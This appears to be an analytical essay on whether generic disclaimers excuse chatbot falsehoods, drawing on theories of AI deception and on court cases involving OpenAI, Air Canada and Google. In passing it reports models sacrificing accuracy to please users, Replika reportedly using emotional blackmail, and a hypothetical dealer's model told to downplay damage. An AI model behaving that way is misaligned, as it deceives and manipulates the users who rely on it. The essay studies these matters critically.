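Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines deception by its effect, which avoids the dispute about machine minds. On his account, an AI system's statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, with all the relevant information and enough time to think. With the repair record and an afternoon to study it, the buyer would have concluded that the frame was bent. The AI system's answer led her away from that conclusion, so it was deceptive regardless of what went on inside the model.

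Tarsney compares people's beliefs with what they would conclude for themselves, because he does not want AI systems to mislead people for their own good. If he compared their beliefs with what the evidence supports instead, a system might be allowed to hide information about vaccine side effects to keep people as confident in vaccines as they should be.

Under this definition, a disclaimer matters only if it affects what people believe. If the sign prompts the buyer to read the repair record, the answer may not mislead her. If she ignores the sign, the answer is as deceptive as it would have been without one.

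However, an honest mechanic with a faulty gauge also leads customers away from what they would believe with full information, and few people would call him deceptive. In *Defining strategic deception*, Thormann (2026) argues that definitions based only on behaviour have serious shortcomings. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of research, defines deception more narrowly, as inducing false beliefs to secure an outcome that benefits the system, so an invented date that helps nobody would not count. Tarsney could reply that his standard is meant for AI systems, which he thinks should be held to a stricter standard than people.

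His reasons for a stricter standard bear on the excuse that everyone expects some dishonesty. He argues that people tolerate one-sided advertising and lawyers' professed confidence in their clients partly because they have learned to expect these things and adjust for them. People are also roughly equal in their ability to persuade, which limits how far one person can exploit another. An AI system that writes a different message for each of a million voters may weaken both protections. Shared expectations may therefore not excuse exaggeration by an AI system, even if they excuse the same exaggeration by a salesman.

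The media scholar Simone Natale uses the term "banal deception" for misleading effects that arise from a technology's ordinary working. *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) explains that a system can mislead people without a hidden motive, because designers can arrange the setting so that people's own habits of thought mislead them. Typing dots and sympathetic phrases, for instance, encourage users to respond as they would to a person. Natale, quoted in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026), says that users "actively exploit their own capacity to fall into deception".

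A chatbot user may enjoy the illusion of talking to someone and still want the facts she is given to be true, so her willingness to play along with the illusion does not excuse factual errors. She may seem to have less to complain about because she helps to deceive herself. People at a play also let themselves be taken in, and the theatre does not wrong them, but they do not rely on the plot for practical decisions such as which car to buy.

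A notice about mistakes does not address the illusion that an AI system is humanlike. In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026) distinguish systems that remind users they are machines from systems that let users assume they are something more. They recommend reminders as the standard for most applications but still regard the humanlike features as a form of deception. They also cite Marchegiani's argument that false beliefs about a chatbot's humanlike nature can undermine users' autonomy even when users know it is a chatbot.

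Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 British and American ChatGPT users who had received what the survey called deceptive answers, most often oversimplified or outdated ones. About 50% held the designers responsible, 21% ChatGPT itself and 10% the users. Yet only 9% always checked its answers. Their opinions about blame show that these users had not knowingly accepted the risk, although they do not settle who deserves the blame.

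### What would make a notice fair

A general notice does little to help users protect themselves. If one in 20 answers from a dealer's AI system is wrong and each takes three minutes to check, a buyer spends an hour for every error she finds. If the system marked two of every 20 answers as doubtful, and the wrong one was always among them, she would need six minutes. A fair notice should therefore let users tell which statements to doubt, and they should have a practical way to check those statements or do without them. This is harder for a customer whose bank has closed its telephone line than for a buyer who can ask the dealer.

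The people described in an answer may have no such choice. Suppose the screen shows buyers a false claim that a rival garage fits stolen parts. The garage's owner never saw the sign and did not agree to bear the risk of the dealer's mistakes, and a buyer cannot agree to it for him.

A notice should also disclose any aims that conflict with the user's. "Can make mistakes" suggests that a model is as likely to overstate a car's damage as to understate it. If a car dealer has instructed the model to play down damage, the notice is true but misleading, because it gives buyers an innocent explanation for errors that all favour the dealer. Tarsney says he relies so blindly on navigation apps that one could easily send him past particular billboards. A warning that routes may contain errors would not prepare him for that.

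Such conflicts can arise without an explicit instruction to mislead. Narwane and colleagues cite concerns that language models sacrifice accuracy to agree with users because they are trained to satisfy human preferences. Babel and colleagues cite reports that the companion chatbot Replika used emotional blackmail to keep people talking. A warning that a system may make factual errors does not cover either problem.

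Other parts of a product, such as its advertising, can also undermine its disclaimer. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, writes in *Google liable for hallucinations* that these companies cannot advertise machines as cleverer than people with doctorates and then blame users for believing the machines. His argument is too hasty, because a system can be both impressive and fallible. Even the best surgeon in a country has patients who die, and she can honestly mention both her record and the risk.

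A disclaimer conflicts with a product that gives users reason not to check its answers. In the German case, Google's summary described a company as known for dubious business practices, then listed warning signs and gave advice. Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026) quotes the court's finding that the summary was self-contained and made no reference to possibly unreliable content. A company that presents answers this way encourages users to rely on them, and it cannot easily undo that with a disclaimer in small print.

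### When the reader already doubted the answer

Warnings helped OpenAI's defence in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. Riehl, a journalist and board member of the Second Amendment Foundation, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the foundation. According to AEI, ChatGPT's replies included warnings that it could not access the internet or the document he had linked to, and that it had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. It later produced a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl found within about 90 minutes that the claim was untrue.

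In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman (2025) quotes the court's reasons for rejecting Walters's claim against OpenAI. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact without trying to verify it, because Riehl had seen repeated disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. The court held that releasing a system known to make mistakes is not negligent in itself, since otherwise no company could operate one, however careful it was. Finally, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

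Lawyers differ on how far the court's reasoning about disclaimers extends. The law firm Benesch reads the court as holding that the output was not defamatory because OpenAI explicitly warns users about inaccuracies. But the court described a reader with Riehl's experience, and Riehl had also received specific warnings about this request. A reader without that experience or those warnings might well have believed the accusation. Goldman thinks the case was so weak that it offers only limited guidance, and he notes that if general disclaimers could defeat a defamation claim, there would be little point in bringing such cases.

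Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes Walters's brief, which compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says she doesn't know whether a story is true and then tells it anyway. The comparison is apt in that the gossip's disclaimer does little to protect the person she is talking about. But unlike a gossip, who knows which story she is spreading, nobody at OpenAI chose the story about Walters.

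### When the customer relied on it

Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot in November 2022, on the day Moffatt's grandmother died. According to the chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with a rule against applying after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the reduction.

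Air Canada argued that the correct information was available elsewhere on its website. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, said the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its site against another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and it ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages.

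The ruling mentions no warning on the chatbot about errors, so it does not decide whether one would have helped Air Canada. The tribunal also rejected a defence based on the airline's contract terms because Air Canada had not supplied them. The reasoning about checking is still relevant, because a link is little use to a customer who has no reason to think the page is more reliable than the chatbot's answer.

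### The defence that everyone knows AI errs

In the German case, which the Munich court decided on 28 May 2026, Google's summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026), Google argued that users could check the linked sources and generally knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court answered that users' ability to disprove a statement by further research does not normally free the person who made it from liability.

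None of the linked sources connected the publishers with the scams. Readers could have discovered this only by opening the links, which most people do not do. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports the court's further argument, in its written judgment, that victims of false summaries would have no legal remedy if the law treated the summaries like search results.

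The court granted an interim injunction against repeating the claims. Google said in June that the decision was not final and again pointed out that people can verify what they read.

Before going to court, the publishers sent Google a letter demanding that it stop. Such a letter weakens the excuse that a general disclaimer provides. A company that does not know which answers are false can at least say that it gave the best warning it could. Once it knows about a particular falsehood and could prevent it, it is more like the dealer who has seen the bent frame. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that American law could likewise hold a company liable if it learns that its software regularly produces a specific falsehood about someone and does not take prompt, reasonable steps to stop it.

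The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in an American court over false statements by its AI. Google failed to have the case dismissed in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't establish that Google is liable.

The rulings are more consistent than their outcomes suggest, because the facts differed. In Georgia, the only known reader doubted the accusation and checked it. In British Columbia, the customer believed the answer and lost money by relying on it. In Munich, anyone who searched for the publishers could see the statements, so one reader's scepticism could not protect the publishers. The courts also applied different laws, and none was deciding whether the company had acted well.

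### What developers ask of their own systems

AI companies also set standards of honesty for their models. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company's Claude models should behave. Its honesty norms apply to sincere assertions, so arguing a side, brainstorming or playing a role the user has set up does not count as lying. Otherwise, it rules out even white lies, as well as false impressions created by true but selective statements.

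OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, sets a default that they should not mislead users, either by making false statements or by deliberately leaving out important information. A user can explicitly override this default, for example by asking a mathematics tutor to make the mistakes students often make.

In both documents, these exceptions apply when the user has asked for a performance or the context makes clear that it is one, not because users have low expectations. Shiffrin similarly excuses the actor but not the advertiser. A user who asks for a persuasive essay knows why it is one-sided, but reading a notice that the system may make mistakes is not the same as asking for them.

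The standards and the notices mostly deal with different failures. A model that sincerely tries to tell the truth can still be wrong, and the notice warns of that. Under both documents, models should also express uncertainty where they have it, which would tell users more than a permanent notice under the chat window. But the documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and aren't evidence that the models always do.

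### How much a notice can excuse

A disclaimer is most convincing as an excuse when the company wants its answers to be true, works to reduce errors and warns users clearly about those that remain. Suppose someone uses such a company's chatbot to settle an argument about a film and gets the wrong year. She knew the risk, could have checked in a minute, and the mistake did her little harm. She has about as much reason to complain as someone who gets wet after a forecast of sunshine. If the company had to guarantee every answer, it might withdraw the service, and she would lose the correct answers as well. This is close to Strudler's idea that people can fairly bear some risks without consenting to be deceived.

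However, the company writes the notice, benefits from it and can easily make it cover every answer. It also has far more control over the error rate than any user. If one line of text excused every mistake, the company would have less reason to prevent them, and its staff might feel freer to release a carelessly made product. The notice also changes only what users expect. Just as the parent who expected a false answer about Saturday night was still owed a true one, a customer who expects a chatbot to make mistakes may still be owed reasonable care.

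A company's responsibility for what its chatbot says depends partly on the subject. A chatbot's developer has no special authority over the date of a film, but an airline decides its own refund rules. If Air Canada had put "This assistant can make mistakes" under its chatbot, Moffatt would still have had to guess which of the airline's two statements to believe. The airline could also have honoured what the chatbot told him.
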